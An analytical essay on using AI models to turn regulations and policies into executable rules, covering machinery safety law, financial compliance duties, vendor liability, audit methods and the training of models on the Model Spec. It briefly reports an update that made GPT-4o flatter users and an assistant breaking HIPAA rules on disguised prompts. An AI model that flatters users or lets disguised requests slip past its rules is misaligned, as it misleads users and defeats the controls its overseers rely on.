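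The tool also has to stay the same. Under IEC 61508 each new version needs qualification, although engineers can reuse earlier evidence if the differences are minor. Providers of online models update and retire them on their own schedules. A company could avoid this problem by running a fixed copy of an open-weight model such as Qwen3-8B on its own computers. This would make the translations more repeatable, but the model could still repeat its mistakes.

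At its higher levels, DO-330 also requires engineers to trace the tool's requirements through its design to its code, but nobody can trace a requirement such as "measure from the nearest moving part" to particular numbers in a neural network.

A general-purpose model is therefore very unlikely to qualify as the unchecked author of safety rules under these standards. It could more easily work as a drafting aid alongside conventional tools. In a system like LabGuard, engineers could qualify the program that turns forms into checks, because its behaviour is fixed and they can define it precisely, but someone would still have to verify the forms.

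### Engineers verify the model's rules

In the simplest arrangement, the packing-cell company uses a model to draft the rules, and the company's engineers verify them before the sale. The company is the manufacturer, just as it would be if its engineers had written the rules themselves. Supplying a drafting tool doesn't make the model provider a manufacturer. The model isn't a safety component either, because it isn't part of the cell and the provider didn't intend it to perform a safety function.

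The company's declaration is sound if the verification is thorough. The experiment with Python programmers showed that people reading generated code can miss about half the faults, so the engineers need to test the cell as well. But the faulty rule would seem to work in a physical test with the arm folded close to its base, because the distance to the base is then almost the same as the distance to the gripper. The engineers would see the error only with the arm stretched towards the test dummy. They are more likely to try that if they design the tests from the risk assessment before looking at the model's code.

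The regulation doesn't settle how much the company must disclose about the model. The technical file must contain test results, and the authorities can ask for the safety code, but the regulation doesn't specifically require the original sentence, the prompt or the name of the model. For autonomous machines that rely on sensors for safety, the file must describe the development and validation processes "where appropriate", which arguably includes the use of a model to write safety rules.

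### The rules go in unverified

A company that loads the model's rules into its cells without checking them is still the manufacturer and can still sign the declaration. The rules don't change after the sale, so they probably don't count as self-evolving, and no notified body would have to examine them. A rule that no one has read could therefore reach a factory with less outside scrutiny than a camera system that learns.

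But the company would have little evidence for its declaration. The regulation requires the company to design the control system so that errors in its logic don't lead to hazardous situations. The 2-metre rule fails that requirement, so the declaration would be wrong from the first day. Once the company had reason to believe this, it would have to correct, withdraw or recall the cells and inform the national authorities of the danger.

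The position is less clear if the cell contains a model that writes rules during operation. On the stricter reading of "self-evolving", a notified body would have to examine the system, but it couldn't examine rules that don't exist yet. It could examine fixed limits that no generated rule can override, such as a minimum distance of 1.5 metres from any moving part. The certificate would then cover the limits, and the model could write rules only within them.

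Even this arrangement has a weakness, because a stricter rule isn't always safer. A rule that stops the arm whenever someone is nearby could leave it pinning a worker against the conveyor. The manufacturer would need to assess what happens when the arm stops as well as when it moves. Neither the regulation nor the amendments establish how a notified body should test a system whose rules will keep changing.

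### The customer adds a rule

Suppose a food factory has bought a properly verified cell that measures from the nearest moving part. Production is slow at night, so a supervisor types, "On the night shift, the arm only needs to stop when someone is within 1 metre." The cell needs at least 1.25 metres, so the new rule is dangerous.

If the cell came with a feature for adding rules in plain language, the manufacturer foresaw this kind of change, so the supervisor's rule is probably not a substantial modification, and the company that built the cell remains the manufacturer. The manufacturer also had to prevent operators from making changes that could lead to hazardous situations. A cell that accepts the 1-metre rule didn't comply with the regulation even before the supervisor typed it, so the original declaration was wrong. The manufacturer would have a weak argument if it said that it foresaw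 the feature but not this sentence, because a request to make the machine faster is one of the most predictable things a customer could type.

The result may be different if the factory connected its own model to the controller without the manufacturer's knowledge. The change is then unforeseen and increases the risk, so it is a substantial modification if it also requires new protection, such as a light curtain (a device that stops the arm when someone breaks a beam) connected to the safety controls. In that case, the factory becomes the manufacturer and has to carry out a new assessment and sign its own declaration.

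If the factory could remove the danger just by restoring the old distance, the change might not count as substantial. The factory then wouldn't become the manufacturer, though it would still have duties to its workers as their employer. The original declaration would no longer describe the cell as it runs. A supervisor who sees the sentence as an ordinary setting is unlikely to order the risk assessment that would show whether the change was substantial.

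Even a sensible new rule can cause trouble if it takes effect while the machine is moving. Partway through each of 400 runs, Waldner and colleagues added a rule that sent the cube back to its starting cell and ended any permission to enter the centre. In 152 runs the cube was already in the centre when the rule was added, usually with permission. The robot moved it out by the next step in 114 of those runs, because another rule covered what to do after a violation. Loading new rules only while the arm is stopped would be safer for a packing cell.

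A manufacturer could also let customers use plain language to choose among rules it has already tested. If the supervisor typed the same sentence, the cell would offer the permitted distances, none below 1.5 metres. The model might still misunderstand the request, but it could select only a rule that the manufacturer had assessed before signing the declaration.

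## Compliance automation in regulated industries

Banks, brokers and hospitals have to comply with their regulators' rules every day, often using software they bought from a vendor. Financial regulators generally treat compliance as a non-delegable duty, which means a firm can pay others to do the work but still has to answer for it. If a vendor's model misreads a reporting rule and a bank files the wrong report as a result, the bank rather than the vendor has usually broken the law.

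Regulators differ over how well a firm must understand what it buys, and over whether a named person has to answer alongside the firm.

### Control over trading limits

A US broker that gives customers access to a stock exchange must check their orders before they reach the market. Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates.

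The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It can delegate some regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final client better. Delegating them requires a written contract and a thorough review, and the first broker still has all its obligations. The first broker's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply.

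The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains how the rule applies when a broker uses tools from an independent vendor or an exchange. The broker must be able to monitor the controls directly, and nobody else may adjust them. It can't just accept the provider's word that they work, even if the provider is an exchange. It should also be ready to show why it chose a particular limit. These answers are the views of SEC staff and aren't binding, but *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, reports that some firms didn't understand how a vendor's controls worked and some let an exchange set their limits without their involvement.

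A broker could probably still use a model to draft its limits. If the model writes a line of code that rejects orders above $1 million, the broker can read, monitor and change that line, which is the actual control. But if the model itself judged each order as it arrived, it would be the control, and the broker would struggle to explain how it worked.

The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", so a broker can suffer a failure without breaking it. In August 2012 a faulty software update at Knight Capital, a large US broker, flooded the market with unintended orders for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC brought its first case under the rule the following year, and Knight paid $12 million. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking adequate safeguards, not just for the software failure.

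### US guidance on banks' models

From 2011, US banks followed guidance called SR 11-7 on how to test and govern the models they use, such as those that predict loan defaults. Three federal agencies replaced it in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), each bank is responsible for managing the risks of its models, including models it buys. The guidance recommends clear roles but doesn't designate an officer who must answer for the models.

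This guidance covers neither the generative AI that translated the bank's transfer cap nor the resulting rule. The agencies excluded generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and they also excluded deterministic rule-based processes. The bank is supposed to choose suitable controls for both under its general risk management. Even where the guidance applies, supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

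The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that federal agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of generative AI. In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general did not want to wait. They wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance.

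In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners that covers generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the term used in a recent executive order. The OCC suggests tighter controls where a failure would do more harm. It notes that a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

The OCC bases risk on consequences, so a bank should put a model that translates instructions into rules in a higher tier than one that drafts memos. Both models only produce drafts, but the translator's drafts can become rules that block payments for every customer. The OCC used AI to help prepare its framework, and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

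Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards and doesn't change banks' legal obligations. A bank may appoint an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI, but the framework doesn't require it to.

### Named managers and boards

The UK goes further in naming who is responsible. Under its senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but it must prove the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

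Regulators have already used the regime to fine a manager who relied on a supplier. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform that Sabis, a technology company in the same group, was to run. After the move, many customers couldn't get into their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The next year they fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 because he hadn't made sure that TSB had enough assurance that Sabis was ready.

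A head of compliance who bought a translation service because the vendor advertised high accuracy might be in a similar position. Testing the service on the bank's own documents and keeping the results would help them show that they took reasonable steps.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most financial firms since January 2025. A firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for complying with financial law, and its management body, usually the board, has ultimate responsibility for technology risk. For important functions, the contract must give the firm and its regulator the right to inspect the provider. An inspection could help them find out whether the provider tests its model, but they couldn't learn from a neural network's code how it will translate a new instruction.

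| Rules | Condition for using a vendor | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | The broker reviews the tools and keeps control of them | The broker, whose chief executive certifies the controls each year |
| US model risk guidance | The bank checks and monitors the vendor's model | The bank |
| UK senior managers regime | The responsible manager takes reasonable steps to supervise the vendor | The firm, and the manager if those steps were missing |
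| EU's DORA | The contract gives rights of inspection for important functions | The firm, with ultimate responsibility for technology risk on its management body |

### Sharing one reading of the rules

Every firm that reports to a regulator has to interpret the same text, so hundreds of firms may pay for the same work. Two projects tried to interpret the text once for all of them.

In November 2017 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England brought banks and technology companies together to turn reporting rules into code that a bank's computers could run on its own data. The group succeeded with a small set of rules. The regulators then ran pilots with several large banks under the name Digital Regulatory Reporting, a financial-sector project similar to Rules as Code.

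The pilots never gave the code legal force. The written rules still applied, and a bank that filed a wrong return was still responsible for it. Holding the bank responsible would be harder to justify if regulators published official code and told banks to run it. The FCA already says it won't take action against a firm for following its guidance, and a bank that ran the FCA's own code could fairly expect the same treatment.

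Members of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, agree on how to read the rules for reporting derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. ISDA then publishes their reading as code, rather than waiting for regulators to write it. It began in 2022 with new US rules and later added those of the EU, the UK and several Asian countries. A bank can run the code or use it to check its own system.

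An agreement among banks on what a rule means doesn't bind a regulator. US rules on swaps, a common kind of derivative, let a firm use a third party for its reporting but keep the firm fully responsible. If ISDA's members have all misread a rule, each is responsible for its own incorrect reports. Members still benefit from sharing a published interpretation, because many firms examine it and a regulator that disagrees can tell them all at once. A vendor's private translation may reach as many firms, but outsiders can't examine it.

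### From policy documents to rules

ISDA's members still have to agree on a reading of a rule before anyone codes it, but a model can now propose a reading in minutes. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline called Policy-to-Tests that turns policy documents into structured rules. They ran it on part of the EU's AI Act, a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, the US HIPAA privacy rule for health records, and Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI.

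The pipeline first splits a document into paragraphs, because single sentences had produced rules with missing qualifiers and overlapping windows of text had produced duplicates. Simple filters can then pick out passages that probably contain a duty, such as those with "must" or a deadline. A model fills in a form for each rule, stating who the rule applies to, what it requires, the hazard, the conditions and any exceptions. A second prompt has a model look for faults in the form, and a third has a model repair them with as few changes as possible. The pipeline then merges rules that seem to repeat each other and marks those that a test could check. For some of these, it also writes example prompts that should pass or fail.

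The result is only loosely "executable". Its form is machine-readable, but the conditions, exceptions and requirements inside it are still English sentences that a person or another model has to turn into code for a policy engine. The transfer cap went wrong at that step, when "transferred" was coded as a sum of requests.

Two people marked up each passage by hand, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Datla and colleagues compared the pipeline's rules with this human version:

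| Document | Passages with at least one matching rule | Similarity of the details (0 to 1) | Rules marked as testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 55% | 0.24 | 33% |
| NIST risk framework | 71% | 0.26 | 44% |
| HIPAA privacy rule | 76% | 0.26 | 86% |
| Microsoft standard | 75% | 0.30 | 75% |

The first column of scores is a weak measure of coverage, because it counts a passage as found if the pipeline produced any rule from it, right or wrong. The scores in the second column, which compares the content of the rules, are low. They may count missed passages as zero, but even then the average for the passages the pipeline found would be only about 0.34 to 0.44. These results do not seem to support the paper's summary, which describes the rules as closely matching strong human baselines.

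The human version wasn't a perfect standard either. The annotators agreed well on which passages contained rules (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on whom a rule applied to (0.63), which is a basic question for a compliance department.

Datla and colleagues also compared two small OpenAI models. The checking and repair steps raised the score for details from 0.36 to 0.39 for the newer GPT-5-mini and from 0.25 to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini. But with these steps, the share of passages GPT-4o-mini found fell from 89% to 80%, although the paper reports that coverage improved for both models. Today's best models would probably do better on all these measures.

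The pipeline sometimes dropped a qualifier, missed a cross-reference that changed who was covered, or confused "may", "should" and "shall". These errors would matter to a regulator. Reading "may" as "shall", for example, turns a permission into a duty. The NIST framework is entirely voluntary, so a company that enforced all 117 rules the pipeline took from it would be imposing requirements that NIST never made.

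### A health-privacy test

Datla and colleagues also tested whether rules from the pipeline changed what an AI assistant did. They took three rules from HIPAA: use patient information only for permitted purposes, don't use genetic information to decide on insurance, and disclose payment for marketing. They built these into a filter on the assistant's answers and tried 60 prompts: 20 ordinary, 20 disguised and 20 that combined several requests.

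The assistant broke the rules in 34% of cases without the filter and 5% with it. On disguised prompts, the rate fell from 58% to 8%. This is good evidence that a filter helps, but little evidence about whether the rule was translated correctly. A model judged each answer against the extracted rule, not HIPAA itself, so this test, like the generated ones for Apple's access rules, couldn't reveal a misreading. The test also didn't measure how often the filter blocked an answer that HIPAA allows, which a hospital would need to know because doctors have to share patient information to treat people.

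### The argument for automating compliance

Much of the pipeline's appeal is its low cost. Processing all four documents cost about $20 in total and took between half an hour and three hours per document. Datla and colleagues estimate that experienced people would have needed roughly 32 to 51 hours to write the same rules, not counting time spent settling disagreements.

In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, Healey and Pearl (2026) argue for using AI to comply with cybersecurity rules. Companies have complained for years that regulators ask for similar things in different ways. Healey and Pearl call the resulting extra work the "harmonization tax" because it takes up security teams' time without making anyone much safer. They argue that AI can do much of this repetitive work, and that most of the savings don't depend on the most advanced agents. They still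 want better regulations, but think it matters less than ever whether regulators make their rules match.

This is persuasive for real duplicates. If five agencies ask how a bank protects its passwords, a model can draft five answers from one set of facts, and a person can check the facts once. It is less persuasive where rules only look alike. A listed US bank has 36 hours to tell its federal supervisor about a serious computer incident, 72 hours to tell New York's regulator if that state licenses it, and four business days to tell investors. The first two periods start when the bank determines that a qualifying incident has occurred. The third starts when it decides that the incident matters to investors. A model that merged all three into one "report within 36 hours" rule would make the bank tell the public before it had decided whether the incident matters to investors.

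Policy-to-Tests did something similar with the AI Act. One provision lets providers use sensitive personal data to detect bias only if other data wouldn't work, and another requires them to record why they needed it. The pipeline classified the two as one obligation and merged them. Yet a provider could write down a reason without having tried other data, which would satisfy the second provision and break the first.

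Conflicting rules also limit what automation can do. If one regulator requires a bank to keep a record and another requires it to delete the same record, a model can point out the conflict but can't give the bank permission to ignore either rule. Lowering the cost of compliance may also make regulators less careful about adding requirements, because firms will complain less. And when a company prepares each regulator's report separately, a mistake in one may show up as a difference from another, but if one model prepares them all from the same misreading, comparing the reports won't reveal the mistake.

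### One misreading for every client

The same thing can happen across a whole market. Suppose a rule requires banks to report the notional amount (the sum used to calculate payments) of every open derivative. Official guidance makes clear that this means the current amount, but a vendor's model writes code that reports the amount at signing. If two banks sign a €100 million swap and later cancel half of it, the code will still report €100 million instead of €50 million.

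EU law has a good way to catch this error when only one bank makes it. Both sides of most derivatives between financial firms have to report the trade, and the databases that collect the reports compare them. If only one bank has misread the rule, its partner reports €50 million and the figures don't match. That bank's reports will conflict with those of many partners, so it is easy to see which side is wrong.

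When both banks use the same vendor, both report €100 million and nothing looks wrong. The table assumes banks choose partners in proportion to market share, and it covers only swaps that the two sides have partly cancelled.

| Who makes the error | A client's wrong reports that don't match its partner's | Wrong reports that match |
|---|---|---|
| One bank with its own software | 100% | 0% |
| All clients of a vendor with 40% of the market | 60% | 40% |
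| All clients of a vendor with 90% of the market | 10% | 90% |

If the vendor has 40% of the market, its error still produces many mismatches, and someone should notice that they all involve its clients. If it has 90%, the few banks that read the rule correctly appear to be wrong, because nine out of ten of their partners disagree with them. Such a bank might well change its correct figures to match its partners' wrong ones.

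Somebody outside the vendor's system would then have to find the error. A client could compare a sample of reports with the signed contracts, or run ISDA's code on the same trades and look for differences. A regulator could compare the reports with a clearing house's records. None of these checks is certain to happen soon. In 2019 the FCA fined one firm, Goldman Sachs International, £34.3 million for errors that affected about 220 million transaction reports over nearly ten years.

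A client that finds a serious flaw has to tell its regulator, but it has no general duty to tell the vendor's other clients. The regulator can ask those clients about the flaw, so early reporting by one client helps the others.

Every client has broken its own duty to report correctly, so regulators could fine them all. They would more likely order corrections and fine only the clients that ignored warnings. The vendor isn't a party to the swaps and doesn't have to report them, so regulators can't penalise it under the reporting rule. Clients could sue the vendor, but standard terms often limit such claims to about a year's fees.

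Relying on a vendor is no defence when the duty is to achieve a result, such as accurate reporting. A bank that files a wrong report has breached that duty however carefully it chose its software, though care may reduce the fine. Care matters more where the duty is to act reasonably. A US broker that had properly tested its vendor's trading controls could argue that they were reasonably designed even though they failed, and a British manager could argue that testing the vendor was a reasonable step. The same error might therefore leave a bank liable but not the manager who bought the software.

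A larger vendor also makes it easier for a bank to argue that it acted reasonably. A bank whose own engineers misread the rule has to explain why nobody caught the mistake, while one that bought the product 90% of its competitors use can say that it did what any sensible bank would do.

### When the firm can't inspect the vendor's model

Placing the duty on the firm works fairly well for a single error if the vendor supplies each rule with the sentence it came from. A bank, for example, can then test the rule on a swap reduced from €100 million to €50 million without seeing inside the model. The bank is also the only party that knows its own contracts.

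The duty is much less fair if the vendor also keeps the rules secret. The Federal Reserve accepts that banks may not receive a vendor's code, data or method, and recommends that they learn what they can about the design and keep comparing the output with what happens. That comparison works for a model that predicts loan defaults, because borrowers eventually repay or don't. But if a reporting rule is misread, the database accepts the report and no later event shows that the figure should have been €50 million. A bank that can't see the rules therefore has to build its own test cases, and it will think of fewer cases than there are rules. A bank that can't do even that shouldn't buy the product for this purpose.

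Strict duties on each firm don't deal well with an error in a vendor's rule that many firms share. The vendor could prevent the error most cheaply, by testing the rule once, but its clients would be fined for it. The clients could press the vendor to test better, or switch to another. That works when there are several good vendors, but hardly at all when one has 90% of the market. Each client also has a reason to leave the checking to the others.

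DORA partly addresses this by letting EU supervisors name a technology provider as critical to the financial system and then inspect it directly. They named 19 in November 2025, including AWS. But they can fine a provider only for refusing to cooperate, not for misreading a rule, and a small company that translates one reporting rule for most of the market might never be named.

Lawmakers have made someone other than the firm responsible before. In the EU, when a small manufacturer uses a swap to protect itself against rising interest rates, the bank on the other side has since 2020 been solely responsible, and legally liable, for reporting the swap on behalf of both. In US health care, a vendor that handles patient records for a hospital can face penalties under HIPAA. That rule would probably not cover a vendor whose model only translated the hospital's privacy policy and never received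 patient records.

The closest precedent is in EU rules on reporting trades in shares and bonds. An investment firm can send its reports through a company that regulators have authorised to submit them. That company, rather than the investment firm, is responsible for any errors that are its fault, but the firm must still take reasonable steps to check the reports. Regulators could authorise vendors of translated rules on similar terms and require them to publish their interpretations of the rules, as ISDA does. That would raise the price of the service and might drive out small vendors. It seems worth it to me once a vendor serves so much of a market that regulators can no longer detect its mistakes from its clients' reports.

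## Auditing the path from instruction to rule

Before a regulator could authorise a vendor to translate rules for a whole market, it would need a way to check the translations. On a smaller scale, a bank's internal auditor needs one too, as does a court trying to establish why a customer's rent payment bounced.

Cranefield and Oren point out that someone who expects to give an account may have to decide in advance what information to preserve. If nobody kept the original instruction, the rejected drafts or the test cases, an auditor will have little to examine later.

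### A record for one rule

An auditor needs the entries below to reconstruct a single rule. The last column fills them in with the details that Palumbo and colleagues published about the airline's cancellation rule, which wrongly required a covered reason from every customer.

| Entry | What to keep | The airline's cancellation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The exact text and its version | Customers can cancel a business-class booking, a booking less than 24 hours old, a flight the airline has cancelled, or a trip with insurance that covers their reason |
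| Model and prompt | The model's version and settings, the full prompt and the list of tools | Not stated |
| Candidate rules | Every draft, including rejected ones | Five separate translations, not all of them equivalent |
| Ambiguities | Each open question, the answer and who gave it | Whether the customer's latest message has to confirm the cancellation |
| Test results | Each case, with the expected decision and the actual one | Full agreement with the judge, including three cancellations, all refused |
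| Approver | Who signed, when, and what they had in front of them | None, because this was an experiment |
| Later changes | Each change to the text, rule, model or tools | None during the test |

The test results would have exposed the error, but only if someone had kept the individual cases. A summary would have shown 100% agreement, but a list of the cases would have shown that none was a cancellation the airline should allow. Someone reading the list would naturally add one, such as a business-class passenger who has no insurance and has simply changed their mind, and would find that the faulty rule refuses it.

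Anyone who had compared the five candidate rules would also have found that they differed on who could cancel, since only two of them passed every later test.

The audit record should include the version of the instruction. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) prints an airline policy from the original edition of the benchmark, while Palumbo and colleagues used its successor. An auditor who compared the rule with the wrong edition might report errors that aren't there. The printed policy also sets the current time as 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. A rule about bookings made in the past 24 hours will give different results if the software uses today's date instead, so the record should also include the date and time the software used.

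The same policy requires the agent to "obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed" before it changes a booking. It doesn't specify whether an earlier "yes" counts. The hand-written rules accepted a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, but some of the translations required it to be in the latest message. The policy also doesn't specify whether one "yes" can cover several changes. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found that, on their strict reading, an AI agent with no rules enforced on it broke the airline's policy in 66.3% of the actions that changed something. When one confirmation could cover a batch of changes, the figure was 36.8%, although the agent's behaviour was the same. An auditor needs the ambiguities entry to interpret either percentage.

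Saving the model and prompt mainly helps an auditor find related mistakes. If one rule turns out to be wrong, the auditor can look up every other rule that the same model wrote from the same prompt. Saving them doesn't guarantee that the auditor can reproduce the rule, since Palumbo and colleagues ran one pipeline five times and got five different policies.

### What each method would have caught

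With a good record, an auditor can check the rule in several ways. They would have had different success with the report's two main examples:

| Method | The misplaced cancellation reason | Counting refused transfers toward the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way tracing between clauses and rules | No | No |
| Comparing independent translations | Yes, if one of them was right | Only if the translations disagreed |
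| Solver-generated cases | Yes, with a correct rule to compare against | Not with Cedar's tools, which can't handle conditions about the past |
| Held-out tests by the rule owner | Yes, if an eligible customer had no covered reason | Yes, if one test included a refused transfer |
| Replay of past requests | Only if the recordings included such a customer | Only if the recordings included a refused transfer |

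Two-way tracing takes little effort and finds omissions quickly, but a rule can link perfectly to its clause and still be useless. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a model translated the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in. The blocked tools included the two the agent needed to log the user in, so no conversation could get past that point.

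Their compiler finds faults like this by checking each rule against the list of tools, without using a model. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. But it looks only for rules that can't work at all, so it would miss the cancellation rule, which did work for customers who had a covered reason.

### Finding the cases where two rules differ

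An auditor can have different people or models translate the same clause without seeing each other's work, then compare the translations. How similar two pieces of code look doesn't reliably show whether they do the same thing. A solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true together, can find the cases where the translations give different results.

The airline's policy, for example, can be reduced to three yes-or-no questions: whether the customer qualifies without insurance, whether they have insurance, and whether their reason is covered. That makes eight kinds of customer. The correct rule and the faulty rule agree on six of them. They differ only on customers who qualify without insurance but lack a covered reason, whether or not those customers have also bought insurance. The rule owner then only has to say whether such a customer can cancel.

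Recordings are much less reliable for finding the same customer. If one in ten cancellation requests came from someone like this, three random recordings would include one only 27% of the time. The airline would need 29 recordings to be 95% sure of having at least one.

Solvers also miss some problems. They compare the logic of two rules but do not check the facts. A solver would not have detected, for instance, that the airline's software failed to recognise a customer's reason. It also reports nothing if every translator made the same choice.

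An auditor with only one candidate specification can test whether it accepts wrong answers. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers rated it "strong". It required every element in the result to appear in both lists, but it didn't require every shared element to appear in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Automated testing revealed the gap. Across the whole set of specifications, such tests found three that people had mislabelled and two with copying errors.

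This kind of test needs some correct answers to start from, and for a business rule only the rule owner can supply them.

### Tests from the rule owner

Held-out tests are cases that the translator never sees. Ideally the rule owner writes them, with the right answer for each, before any code exists. For the bank, one test might be the $5,000 transfer that follows a refused one.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) shows why the answers should come from the rule owner rather than an engineer. A model compiled 16 rules from the airline's policy, and they gave the expected decision on 32 of 33 hand-written tests. Comparing the rules with the benchmark's reference solutions then led the researchers to remove a rule that blocked cancellations when the customer had already flown part of the journey. They also changed a rule that treated a switch from New York's JFK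 airport to nearby LaGuardia as a change of destination.

Yet Palumbo and colleagues' hand-written policy forbids cancelling partly flown trips. Two research teams worked carefully from the same airline benchmark and reached opposite conclusions. If either team had written a test for this case, the test would have confirmed that team's reading. Only the airline could have settled the question, which was impossible here because the benchmark's airline is fictional.

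Rule owners can miss problems too, because they tend to think of ordinary cases. A compliance officer may never imagine a refused transfer followed by a smaller one. Combining the methods helps, because a solver or a second translation can reveal the unusual case and the officer can decide what should happen in it.

The tests also have to stay hidden from the translator. If it keeps revising a rule until the rule passes them, they no longer measure how the rule handles new cases, as the airline's translations showed.

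### Replay after an update

In a replay, an auditor runs a rule over recordings of past requests to see which ones it would have refused. Yu and colleagues did this with conversations in which an agent had completed its task without any rules in force. One rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls to a tool in those conversations, so the rule was almost certainly wrong.

Yu and colleagues flagged a rule only if it refused at least 90% of such calls, and no rule in their two main tests reached that level. The airline's cancellation rule might not have reached that level either, because it refused only the eligible customers who lacked a covered reason. The researchers sensibly describe replay as a way to screen rules, not to certify them.

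Replay also helps when the bank puts its document through an updated model. An auditor can run the old and new rules on the same recordings and ask the rule owner about every decision that changed.

A rule's effect can change even when its code stays the same. Palumbo and colleagues' system lets a rule call a classifier, for example to judge what a customer meant. If a company updates such a classifier, the rule may start to refuse different people. Auditors would miss this if they compared only the code, so the record needs to include the version of every model the rule calls.

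The main weakness of replay is that recordings reflect the rules in force when they were made. Customers who have learned that a second transfer will fail may stop attempting one. Their requests won't appear in the recordings, so the auditor won't see how a new rule would affect them.

### When the checker shares the translator's mistake

Companies will want models to do much of this checking, because people are slow and expensive. One common check is to have a model translate the rule back into English, but Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, point out that this can miss a systematic error in the original translation. Suppose an instruction caps the amount transferred, but a model treats "transferred" and "requested" as synonyms and writes a cap on the amount requested. A second copy of the model accurately describes the code as a cap on requested amounts. A third copy compares that description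 with the instruction and finds no difference, because it also treats the two words as synonyms.

Suppose two models each misread 4% of the 2,000 sentences in an insurer's claims manual, or 80 sentences each. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about three sentences, and comparing their work will reveal nearly all the mistakes. If the models share half their errors, the comparison will miss about 40 wrong rules.

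Related models are likely to share errors because they learned from much of the same text. They will tend to give a word its common meaning even when the rule owner meant a rarer one. Using a larger model doesn't necessarily help. When Yu and colleagues tried a leading model in place of their small one, six of its 91 candidate rules relied on information that the tool doesn't receive, a fault also found in the small model's rules.

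A model from another company may read the text differently. In *CrossAudit* (2026), one auditor from the GPT family and one from the Claude family checked the same scientific work against the same rulebook. The GPT auditor reported 113 problems and blocked all 30 pieces of work, while the Claude auditor reported 63 problems. They disagreed over one rule in particular. The Claude auditor read it according to its purpose and found nothing wrong. The researchers then gave that rule a clearer scope. Whichever auditor was right, the disagreement was useful because it exposed loose wording. But the study ran one pair of models once, so the difference may have come from the prompts or from chance.

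Clark and Katz go further and take the model out of the final check. Their tool works out the possible logical readings of a sentence using a grammar of English that linguists built by hand. For example, "every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read a different one. A solver then compares the model's translation with these readings, and the tool accepts the translation if it is equivalent to any of them. If it finds no match, the tool rejects the translation only if it has searched every reading the grammar allows. Otherwise it gives no verdict.

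The tool was almost always right when it gave a verdict on a sentence, and it did much better than models used as judges. But it gives no verdict on constructions it can't handle, and these are probably more common in long policy sentences than in the short statements in logic benchmarks.

The tool also can't choose between two legitimate readings of a sentence. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one. The tool would accept either version of the student sentence, and it can't determine which transfers a bank wants to count. When the researchers showed a model the closest acceptable reading, the model repaired 62.6% of its rejected translations, compared with 22.8% when it received only feedback. Using this method for an organisation's rules carries some risk, since the closest acceptable reading may not be the one the rule owner meant.

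### Principles that become tendencies

AI companies also translate written instructions, but into a model's behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are long public documents describing how the companies want their models to act. The companies use models to help train on these principles. A model might write example conversations that illustrate a principle, or grade answers by how well they follow it. Training then makes the approved kind of answer more likely.

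This process gives a model a tendency to follow a principle, not an enforceable rule. The bank's policy engine refuses every transfer above the cap, whatever reason the agent gives. Nothing outside the model blocks an answer that breaks the principle, except the separate filters that companies add for some dangerous requests. An auditor also has no code to read, and would have to apply the tests for a translated policy, coverage and faithfulness, to the model's behaviour across an endless range of conversations.

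OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how the company's models behave, and acknowledges several reasons why they fall short of it. Training may not have caught up with the latest text, or may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

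Much of the audit record for OpenAI's Model Spec is missing. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know which version OpenAI used to train a given model. A model's behaviour can also change later while the document stays the same, which can make the change hard to trace. In April 2025, for example, an update to GPT-4o made it flatter its users, contrary to the Model Spec.

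The documents are also ambiguous. Xie and colleagues split the Model Spec into 405 rules and had a model search for pairs that conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and people confirmed five. In one of them, a user asks for explanatory comments on code that contains a syntax error, and wants only the code back. A model can't follow both the principle that forbids changes the user didn't ask for and the one that requires code to run. OpenAI responded positively to the findings and began discussing them internally.

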